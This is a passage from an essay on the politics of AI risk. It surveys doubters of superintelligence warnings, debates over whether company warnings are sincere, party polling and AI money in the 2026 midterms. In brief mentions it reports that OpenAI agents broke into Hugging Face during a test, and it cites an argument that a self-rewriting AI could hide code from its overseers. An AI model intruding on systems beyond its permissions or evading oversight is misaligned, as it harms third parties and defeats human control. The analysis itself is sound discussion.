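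Organised interests don't explain the difference either. DuPont's money and expertise didn't create a lasting party split over ozone, while COVID-19 divided the parties before any industry could have run a long campaign of doubt. GM food fits poorly with Jochim's view that parties fight when groups with competing interests mobilise, because such groups fought over it for decades without dividing the parties. It may matter more whether the groups are already allied with different parties.

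Nuclear winter is another exception. It had politically motivated people on both sides, and nobody could prove either side wrong, but doubt did not harden, perhaps because the policy dispute that kept people interested ended. People may need a continuing reason to express doubt for it to last as a political position.

Both of the hardened cases involved party cues and burdensome remedies, so the table can't separate their effects. In the COVID-19 survey, the partisan gap for washing hands, which is a small burden, was about half the gap for avoiding contact, as one would expect if burden mattered. But looking for information about the virus is also a small burden, and it had the widest gap of any behaviour, at 19 points, so burden can't be the only thing that divided people.

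Timing could matter too, because American parties were further apart in 2020 than in 1987. A new virus might have divided them less in Reagan's time, and the ozone hole might divide them more today. Leaders' signals could be a result of division as well as a cause, if politicians take sides because they see that their voters already disagree.

Five chosen cases can suggest causes like these but can't establish them. The table's four conditions could combine in 16 ways even if each were simply present or absent, and six disputes can cover at most six of those combinations. The entries are also judgements made after the outcome was known, and it is easy to call party cues "strong" once the parties have split. A better test would rate many disputes on these conditions early on and predict which would divide the parties. Kahan and Rejeski made such a prediction about nanotechnology, supported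 by experiments, and so far it has been wrong.

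## Who doubts the dangers of advanced AI, and on what grounds?

AI, unlike nanotechnology, has prominent people arguing about it in public, including the president, investors and the people who build the systems. Many of them doubt the warnings about its dangers. Their doubts differ, and some of them would disagree about nearly everything else.

### Powerful but slow

Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of AGI risk meaningless. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. A company may invent a better method quickly, but other companies then have to turn it into products, customers have to decide to use them, and industries have to reorganise around them. Each stage can only happen so fast, so a sudden jump in what AI can do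 in a laboratory need not cause a sudden jump in its effects on the world.

They expect people to stay in control during this period, and more and more jobs to involve supervising AI. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. If AI does turn out to be normal, they think its harms should resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would make things much worse. They prefer *resilience*, making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said "we're not AI skeptics" and welcomed research on threats to human existence.

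The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's effect on the economy but not their account of its risks. He argued that AI acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, which could justify governments keeping some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their argument about risk, unlike their argument about jobs, doesn't rely on slow adoption, because attackers can use a new ability at once. They said the danger depends on whether the ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. They warned that governments that neglect this preparation may be forced into harsher, less effective measures.

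Slow adoption doesn't prevent laboratory accidents either. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the pace of customer adoption made no difference.

In reply, people who worry about advanced AI focus on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic warned that this might increase the risk of humans losing control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that within a year or two, each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

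In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Narayanan replied that many companies already have AI write almost all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in AI research, because people will still have to do whatever nobody can specify as a task. His forecast will be wrong if AI comes to lead nearly all of the research and progress suddenly speeds up.

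In the same reply, he said that people stay in control because the process still needs them, and that fully automated self-improvement could end this. He thinks automated self-improvement is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. So a leading doubter agrees with the worriers that this development could be dangerous, but disagrees with them about how close it is and whether it would lead to superintelligence.

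The 2026 evidence on how close advanced AI is does not clearly support either side. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Narayanan, whose group ran the study, doesn't base his argument on it, because AI may soon overcome the limitations it showed.

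*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. More important for politics, a reviewer at the legal journal Jotwell noticed that the essay's title would fit on a bumper sticker. The reviewer also points out that the argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes. A politician could easily use the slogan against such laws anyway, and Baum feared that others might use honest doubts in this way.

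### Hype that serves the companies

Other doubters think talk of superintelligence is a way of gaining power. James O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay for the magazine Noema, points out that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often building it. In his account, an executive who predicts catastrophe becomes the reluctant guardian whom society can't do without. That role attracts investment and makes ordinary regulation look trivial. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to the warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm already controls, or to the moderators who suffer trauma from filtering violent material for AI companies.

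O'Sullivan also distrusts the timing of the predictions. Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI in a couple of decades, which is soon enough to justify large investments but distant enough to put off accountability. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also attack the industry's hype in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) cites the book for the view that focusing on existential risk diverts people from nearer problems such as lost jobs and misinformation.

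O'Sullivan doubts one danger but is alarmed by others. He says his argument doesn't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. He would consider requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it, and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who worry about advanced AI want the same measures.

They reply that governments can deal with both kinds of harm. O'Sullivan's own examples partly support this. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights and labour as well as the largest models, and the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms. O'Sullivan objects that the order's strongest duties applied to the largest models, but President Trump had revoked the whole order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. The failed predictions are a fair reason to distrust a new one, though they would also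 have failed if human-level AI were now ten years away.

Distrust of large companies can also lead people to take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. Sanders, who has opposed corporate power for decades, cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

### The wrong kind of machine

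Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September 2026, a day after several Anthropic employees said that AI might kill billions of people within years. Newport thinks that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. When companies say their models will work out the missing steps themselves, he thinks they are repeating an idea from the 1960s that lets people avoid the technical details.

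Newport still thinks the AI companies are dangerous. In his view, the Hugging Face intrusion happened because OpenAI gave ordinary agents hazardous features, removed their restrictions and released large numbers of them with poor containment. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing. He blames the companies' faith in superintelligence for this carelessness, so his doubts about AI's capabilities lead him to want outside regulation.

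LeCun also doubts today's methods. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), in the French magazine Alliancy, quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Koçak and colleagues reconstruct from a podcast interview his separate argument that superintelligence would be manageable if it came. He expects it to emerge gradually. He thinks everyone will have an AI assistant that works like a spam filter and is at least as capable as any AI that tries to manipulate them. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and countermeasures to follow each new threat as they have before.

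Yampolskiy replies that countermeasures work when people survive the first attack, but an extinction leaves nobody to learn from it. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to the most complex software ever written running without a single bug for a century or more. A system that can rewrite itself could also store parts of its code where its overseers cannot reach them. His case is weak where it demands a permanent guarantee, which no technology offers, and LeCun's is weak because his defence relies on trustworthy AI assistants. The two men would agree on much more if they knew whether people could recover from the first serious failure.

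One claim about capability has been tested. A reader replied to Newport that the best models had scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Figures from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the benchmark, are more complicated. The best score in March was 0.5%, though people can solve all the tasks. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

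Even the lower figure is strong evidence against the view that such systems would keep failing at unfamiliar puzzles. It is weaker evidence against Newport's view, since he could say that solving puzzles is far from superintelligence, or that OpenAI needed new ideas as well as larger models. But if sceptics had said beforehand which abilities were "many key innovations away", readers could now check how many of those abilities AI systems have.

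An older claim of this kind, from Carnegie Endowment (2023), is holding up better. It credited AI's celebrated scientific discoveries to the scientists who had recast problems into a form that AI could handle. In November 2026 Common Dreams reported that a mathematician at Anthropic believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with Claude's help. Nobody had verified the proof. Even if the proof is right, the report describes a person working with a machine, roughly as Carnegie did.

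### Rules, rivals and government power

Some investors and officials worry more about what frightened governments will do than about AI itself. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI is software with no wants of its own, and that the greatest risk is China winning the race to develop it. In another 2023 piece, quoted in *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), he calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". If AI will cure diseases and make everyone richer, delaying it also harms people, as Bostrom argues about those now alive.

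President Trump has given China as his main reason for opposing a slowdown in AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and a slower pace of development in both America and China. Trump rejected the idea at once because America might lose its lead, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* (2026). Two weeks later he sat with AI executives at the White House and promised "tremendous self-regulation". These statements show that he doubts Amodei's remedy, but not how dangerous he thinks AI is.

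An argument about China still depends on some estimate of the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that racing raises America's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and the chance of a catastrophe that destroys both countries from 5% to 10%. Racing is then worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be less than four times as bad as coming second. If racing adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk, it is worthwhile as long as the catastrophe would be less than 200 times as bad.

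People who worry about advanced AI also argue that building it first is no advantage if nobody can control it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. Their case is weak on verification, because a slowdown only works if each country can tell whether the other is cheating. Amodei himself admits that getting China to slow down would be hard.

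Libertarians have another objection, which is more about government power at home. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) notes that many states define an emergency so broadly that a governor could declare one over AI, then suspend laws, restrict movement and take private property. It recommends setting limits in advance and requiring objective evidence, so that a company's internal warning wouldn't be enough by itself. Another Cato essay, *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), grants that this year's models can carry out advanced cyberattacks and have raised some concern about loss of control, but objects that the government can punish AI companies without clear rules or published reasons. Someone worried about AI could accept both arguments and ask only for a well-written law.

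| Doubter | Will superintelligence arrive? | How dangerous is AI? | What should happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Reject the usual idea of it | Misuse is a real risk, and fully automated self-improvement could be | Build resilience, avoid drastic limits |
| O'Sullivan | Leaves it open | Already harming workers and democracy | Democratic control of AI |
| Newport | Not from today's methods | Could cause serious hacking | Intervene against the leading laboratories |
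| LeCun | Gradually, by other methods | Manageable | Develop countermeasures along the way |
| Andreessen | Expects very powerful AI | Small compared with losing to China | Build quickly |
| Trump | Unclear | Unclear | Self-regulation, and stay ahead of China |
| Cato Institute | No stated position | Some serious risks | Limit the government's powers in advance |

Among these doubters, O'Sullivan objects to corporate power from the left, while Andreessen and Trump object to restrictions from the right. A Democrat and a Republican could both call fears of superintelligence overblown, one believing that AI companies want to escape regulation and the other that they want to be regulated. As long as both parties have prominent doubters, voters can't tell much about someone's party from their doubt alone.

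### Where the arguments diverge

Evidence would do little to bring doubters and worriers together if they had different values. To find the source of their disagreement, Koçak and colleagues analyzed 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, often about AI. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third compared the results and selected which to keep. The models also inferred premises that guests relied on but didn't state.

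The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which produced 9,182 pairs, and 82% of these contradicted each other. For each such pair, the models looked for the "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. They sorted the roots by type:

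| Type of premise | Example from LeCun or Yampolskiy | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | An AI assistant will block manipulative AI | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI will keep improving and start modifying itself | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | No complex software has stayed free of bugs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

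Causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, though they make up a much smaller share of what the guests said. Values account for about a ninth, and definitions make up the rest. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. The 2023 forecasting project reached a similar conclusion.

Values mattered more when guests discussed whether an AI companion can replace a human companion. Some accepted that AI companions reduce loneliness but denied that this counted as real connection. There were too few of these conclusions to be sure of the difference, but the result suggests the method can detect a clash of values when there is one.

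The podcast's guests are mostly technologists and academics, so the findings can't show why voters or senators disagree. Koçak and colleagues examine only what people said, not their motives. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but those checks didn't cover the later classification of disagreements. Two of the three models also came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a stake in the dispute. Still, the result is encouraging because research can, in principle, narrow a disagreement about causes, and events can settle some forecasts. Koçak and colleagues worry that these disputes could become conflicts of identity and value, which would be harder to resolve.

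### Are the warnings self-serving?

Unlike tobacco companies, some leading AI companies say their product might kill everyone. Many doubters think these warnings are a sales pitch or a bid for favourable rules.

GZERO Media argues that warnings about AI serve the developers' commercial interests, a charge *Nature*'s editors had also made. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public while spending enormous amounts of borrowed money. A call to slow down is convenient for a company that is struggling to finance and build its data centres. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) notes that some people treat the developers' alarm as proof of danger, while others treat it as proof that the developers want relief from a spending race nobody can win.

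Some doubters argue that AI companies encourage fear of AI because they would gain from regulation. Andreessen's 2023 essay borrowed a phrase from economics, "Baptists and bootleggers", to make this argument. In the usual telling, Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol because they thought drink was harmful, and bootleggers welcomed it because it shut down their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks AI executives who ask for regulation are the bootleggers, since it would protect their companies from competition. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

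Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, is similarly suspicious from the left. In *Slippery slop* (2026), she says that Amodei's warnings lead to a proposal for companies to police themselves, with an antitrust exemption so they can coordinate. She compares this to Meta's attempts at self-governance from about 2018, which she thinks were meant to keep regulators away. Sacks thought Anthropic wanted too much regulation, while Khan thinks it wants too little. They can't both be right about the same proposal, though a company could want strict rules for small rivals and loose ones for itself.

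There is good evidence that alarm about AI can go together with investment in it. Recursive Superintelligence, a company founded to build self-improving AI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Companies that warn about AI also keep building it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who is more worried than Amodei, criticised him for saying that AI might kill everyone while discouraging anything too costly and committing himself to the race. A warning would probably look much like that whether it was designed for marketing or was a sincere one from someone who believes that less careful rivals will go ahead regardless.

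The best evidence against the charge comes from people who gave something up. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were gambling with people's lives. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then estimated a chance of around 10% that AI would kill everyone within a decade, but he still works there.

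Actions that require a large sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than actions that require little. Suppose 80% of executives who believed in the danger would warn about it, and 60% of those who didn't would do so for gain. A warning then multiplies the odds that an executive is sincere by only about 1.3. If 2% of employees who believed in the danger would resign over it, and 0.1% of those who didn't would resign and falsely give it as their reason, such a resignation multiplies the odds of sincerity by 20. These figures are invented, but the difference between them is plausible. Neither ratio measures whether the danger is real, because a sincere person can be wrong.

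Anthropic's caution has also lost it business. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. As Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, explains in Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* (2026), the Pentagon then dropped the company and labelled its product a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for firms under foreign control. This shows that Anthropic will sometimes put a principle ahead of a sale, but the dispute had nothing to do with superintelligence, and a reputation for principle can help sales elsewhere.

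The charge that warnings are marketing also can't apply to everyone who makes them. Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy don't sell AI models, and Hinton gave up his job at Google. It seems likely that many warnings are sincere and that the companies' specific proposals still deserve suspicion. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, similarly allow that the executives' motives may be selfish but say that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The ozone hole was real even though DuPont stood to profit from limits on CFCs.

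### Baum's expectations, eight years later

Baum expected AI companies to resist regulation if it threatened their profits, and Meta has done so. Platformer reported in August 2026 that the company had created four political committees to fight state AI laws. Baum had thought Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta's voting shares might let him resist shareholders who wanted to spread doubt, but Baum wasn't confident of this because Zuckerberg was already a sceptic.

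But not everyone at Meta doubts the dangers. In November 2026 its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI and urged the industry to change course. Narayanan quotes an OpenAI statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. Baum had expected the people who build AI to be a lasting source of persuasive doubt, but many of them now warn persuasively about its dangers.

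His expectation about computer scientists has proved partly right. Doubt about superintelligence is still common among them, and the best-known doubters include LeCun, Marcus and Newport. He also suspected some academics of wanting to protect their field, but that motive fits Newport and Marcus poorly because both want governments to restrain the companies that now spend the most on AI.

Baum also thought politicised doubt would appeal to people who favour free markets, as Andreessen does. His 2018 examples didn't include critics like O'Sullivan, who dislike the companies and doubt the catastrophe for the same reason.

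Baum expected companies mainly to dispute that superintelligence was dangerous or possible, but in 2026 the clearer conflict is over remedies. Khan accuses Anthropic of something close to the other tactic Baum foresaw, expressing concern in order to avoid regulation. Neither Khan nor Baum has evidence of what the executives privately believe. Nobody has yet compared a leading AI company's internal records with its public warnings, as Supran and colleagues did for ExxonMobil.

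## Are parties and voters dividing over AI risk?

By the November 2026 midterms, many Democrats were campaigning against the AI industry while President Trump defended it. But each party had prominent dissenters, and supporters of both were worried about AI. To tell whether voters are dividing over AI risk, we need to separate what they believe about the danger from what they want done about it, and check whether pollsters asked the same question each time.

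### What the polls found

In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI threatened humanity, according to The Messenger. Trump voters were more worried than Biden voters. When Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked a national sample a similar question in April 2025, Democrats were a little more worried than Republicans.

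In September 2026, Politico published a poll taken just after Anthropic employees warned that AI might kill everyone. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by 2024 vote. Public First, the London firm that ran the poll, shares its name with an American campaign group discussed below. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports the results of an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on the speed of AI development.

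| Date | Poll | View, in brief | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, by 2020 vote | AI threatens humanity | 60% | 70% | 10 (Republicans higher) |
| April 2025 | UMass Amherst, by party | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| April 2025 | UMass Amherst, by party | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 |
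| September 2026 | Politico, 2,064 adults, by 2024 vote | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| September 2026 | Politico, same sample | Development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC, by party | AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters | About half | Roughly 20–25 |

These figures don't form a trend, because the polls used different questions. Someone who thinks AI will destroy jobs might say that it threatens humanity but deny that it will destroy humanity. Some polls also group people by how they voted and others by the party they support, so they leave out different people.

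The change between 2023 and 2025 could still be real. A Democrat was president in 2023 and a Republican in 2025, and people may worry more about a technology when they distrust the government overseeing it. Republicans seem to have reacted this way to Ebola under Obama. But two polls with different questions can't show whether that happened here.

### Do the parties disagree about the danger or the remedy?

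In a poll reported by The Blaze, 72% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, a gap of 11 points. The Blaze emphasised that the same share of each side, 17%, thought this almost certain. Democratic voters were more likely to see a significant risk (26% compared with 17%) and slightly more likely to see a moderate one (29% compared with 27%). If the poll included about 700 voters from each side, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points.

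The gap on pausing AI development was 14 points (58% of Democratic voters and 44% of Republican voters supported a pause), only slightly wider than the 11-point gap on whether AI poses at least a moderate risk (72% and 61%). If everyone who wanted a pause saw at least a moderate risk, then 81% of the Democratic voters who saw such a risk wanted a pause, compared with 72% of the Republican voters who did. If the Republican rate had also been 81%, about 49% of all Republican voters would have supported a pause, and the gap would have been 9 points instead of 14. On this assumption, most of the disagreement about a pause goes with disagreement about the danger. The real figure depends on how each person answered both questions.

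The remaining disagreement probably has something to do with China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's own summary that many Americans, particularly Trump's voters, also want to keep a lead over other countries. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth and competition with China as highly important. A person with those priorities could think AI is dangerous and still oppose a pause.

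Milder measures are more popular than a pause. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, CNN, 2025) reports that 80% of adults told Gallup in September 2025 that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll, including most supporters of both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only 48% in Politico's poll wanted a pause. *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (UA.News) reports that 52% of registered voters in a CNBC survey wanted companies to pause work on advanced AI until Congress passed rules.

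Eichen and colleagues found a 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in support for strict regulation. Party made no significant difference once they accounted for ideology, age, education and other characteristics, but party and ideology overlap so much that removing the effect of one removes much of the other.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

Few surveys about AI have repeated a question and published the results for each party. The best example covers local officials rather than voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI.

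Between 2022 and 2023, support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democratic ones, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. The odds that a Democratic official supported regulation went from about four times a Republican's to two and a half times, so the fact that Democrats had less room to rise doesn't fully explain the narrowing.

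Local officials in both parties had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but differed more over policies. This matches the 2021 survey of state legislators. Both surveys came before AI was a campaign issue, though, and 52% of the local officials said they didn't know enough to make decisions about it. Some may have adopted firmer views once their party took a position.

There is less evidence of a divide among voters. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 found 63% extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. Worry rose by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents. If Democrats and Republicans each made up 43% of voters and independents 14%, the overall increase implies a rise of about 3 points among Republicans.

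On those assumptions, Democrats' worry rose by 7 points more than Republicans'. With about 430 people from each party in each poll, chance could easily produce a difference that large. A Pew Research Center poll published a month earlier, which Gold also describes, found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Voters' worry may have started to divide by party in late 2025, but these polls are not enough to establish that.

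### Where the politicians stand

The clearest agreement between the parties came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the ban, states that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure. Eichen and colleagues note that 17 Republican governors and state legislators and attorneys general from both parties had opposed it.

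A senator could vote this way without worrying about AI. The ban would have let Washington override the states, which many Republicans dislike on any subject, and governors had an interest in keeping their own powers. The vote therefore showed that the parties could unite against one way of helping the industry, but it revealed little about how dangerous senators thought AI was.

Trump and Bernie Sanders have since given voters sharply different cues. Trump refuses to slow AI development, while Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. Some Democrats have also raised the risk. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level AI agency. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of human extinction in his victory speech.

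Other Democrats are closer to the industry. Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who had the industry's financial support, said he had concerns about AI but stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". House Democrats set up a commission in December 2025 to develop AI policy with help from AI companies.

Several Republicans have departed from Trump's position. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI bill of rights, which failed to pass in 2026. Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate to succeed him, signalled support for it and announced a federal bill to regulate data centres, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

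Some politicians changed position after public pressure. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general and the Republican candidate for the Senate, also abruptly reversed his position. These reversals show that a Republican could still defy the president on data centres, but not that either man had become worried about advanced AI.

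### Which side spent more?

Two networks of political committees did most of the spending on AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would override state laws. Its main backers are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. Public First wants stricter rules, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit arm. Each network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans.

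The networks announced larger sums than official records show. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Its main committee told the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees spending in federal elections, that it had received $50.3 million by the end of that year, spent $11.0 million and had $39.3 million left (Leading the Future, 2026). The larger figure may include pledges or money given to other parts of the network.

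Estimates of the spending itself also differ:

| Source of the count | What it covers | For lighter rules | For stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC | FEC filings to 20 October | About $34 million | About $39 million |
| Transformer, a publication about AI | Spending for or against federal candidates that groups had reported to the FEC by 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Bloomberg-style campaign totals | The two main networks, partly from their own figures | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |

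The totals in the last row come from a syndicated news report, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, reproduces Transformer's count.

The groups that want stricter rules are ahead in all three counts, but the size of their lead varies. The higher totals probably include spending outside federal races, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on ads for Donalds, who was running for governor. That doesn't explain why Transformer's figure for the industry side is lower than CNBC's earlier one. Transformer may have missed some filings. Press reports put the industry network's spending on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, at $4.8 million, while Gage found only $3.2 million in the FEC record. CNBC's figures add up to $73 million,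 but CNBC gives a total of about $78.5 million.

The two networks didn't spend along party lines. In Florida's 25th congressional district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Their most expensive fight was over a Democratic congressional primary in June, in which Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, was running. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, and he lost 39% to 35%. An observer quoted in Fortune (2026) called it the only race up to then in which the two sides had fought each other.

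Curi notes that the networks' advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI, so voters could hardly have learned from them where each party stood on it. Democratic candidates were more direct. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report based on Politico's research, says that no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but that 659 did in the 2026 campaign and another 387 attacked large technology companies.

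Voters could also have noticed which party the industry's richest donors preferred. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Elon Musk spent far more than either AI network (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*; NDTV Profit).

### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Groups on both sides of the AI dispute had some success. The industry group Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, and Gage counts three competitive general-election races that the group entered and lost.

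Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to defeat candidates they considered too close to the industry. Gage credits them with 11 defeats in 11 attempts. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 defeats involve ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each of those nine had an 85% chance of losing in such a bad year for the party, regardless of what anyone said about AI, and their results were independent, all nine would lose about 23% of the time. The actual chance would be higher because a national swing affects all nine races.

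Public First backed candidates in both parties for similar reasons, so its results allow a rough comparison between the parties. Gage lists four Democrats it supported in the general election, all of whom won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. If support for AI safety had been decisive, the Republicans should have done better. The nine contests differ in many other ways, but the pattern looks much more like a Democratic wave than a vote for AI regulation.

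Polls suggest that AI mattered to voters but decided few votes. In an NBC exit poll, 23% said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% said they were a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. Other reports describe the combined 56% as covering both AI and data centres. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that fewer than 1% of voters in an October poll by The New York Times and Siena called AI and data centres their most important issue, and that Gallup found they ranked tenth of 11 issues. These findings are compatible because a voter can consider several issues major but only one the most important.

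Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. That share may be too high, since Cato gives figures of 55% to 58% for Mississippi, Texas and Ohio. Even the lower figures show widespread concern, but harm to society includes lost jobs and misinformation as well as catastrophe.

Some survey researchers think opposition to data centres helped the Democrats in the midterms. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) describes their August 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, in which opponents of data centres preferred the local Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic differences. But a single poll can't show whether opposition to data centres led people to favour Democrats, or whether people turned against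 data centres because they already opposed Trump, who was promoting them.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll also opposed a new data centre in their area. These Republicans still mostly voted for their party, despite disagreeing with the president on this issue.

### What a vote on data centres measures

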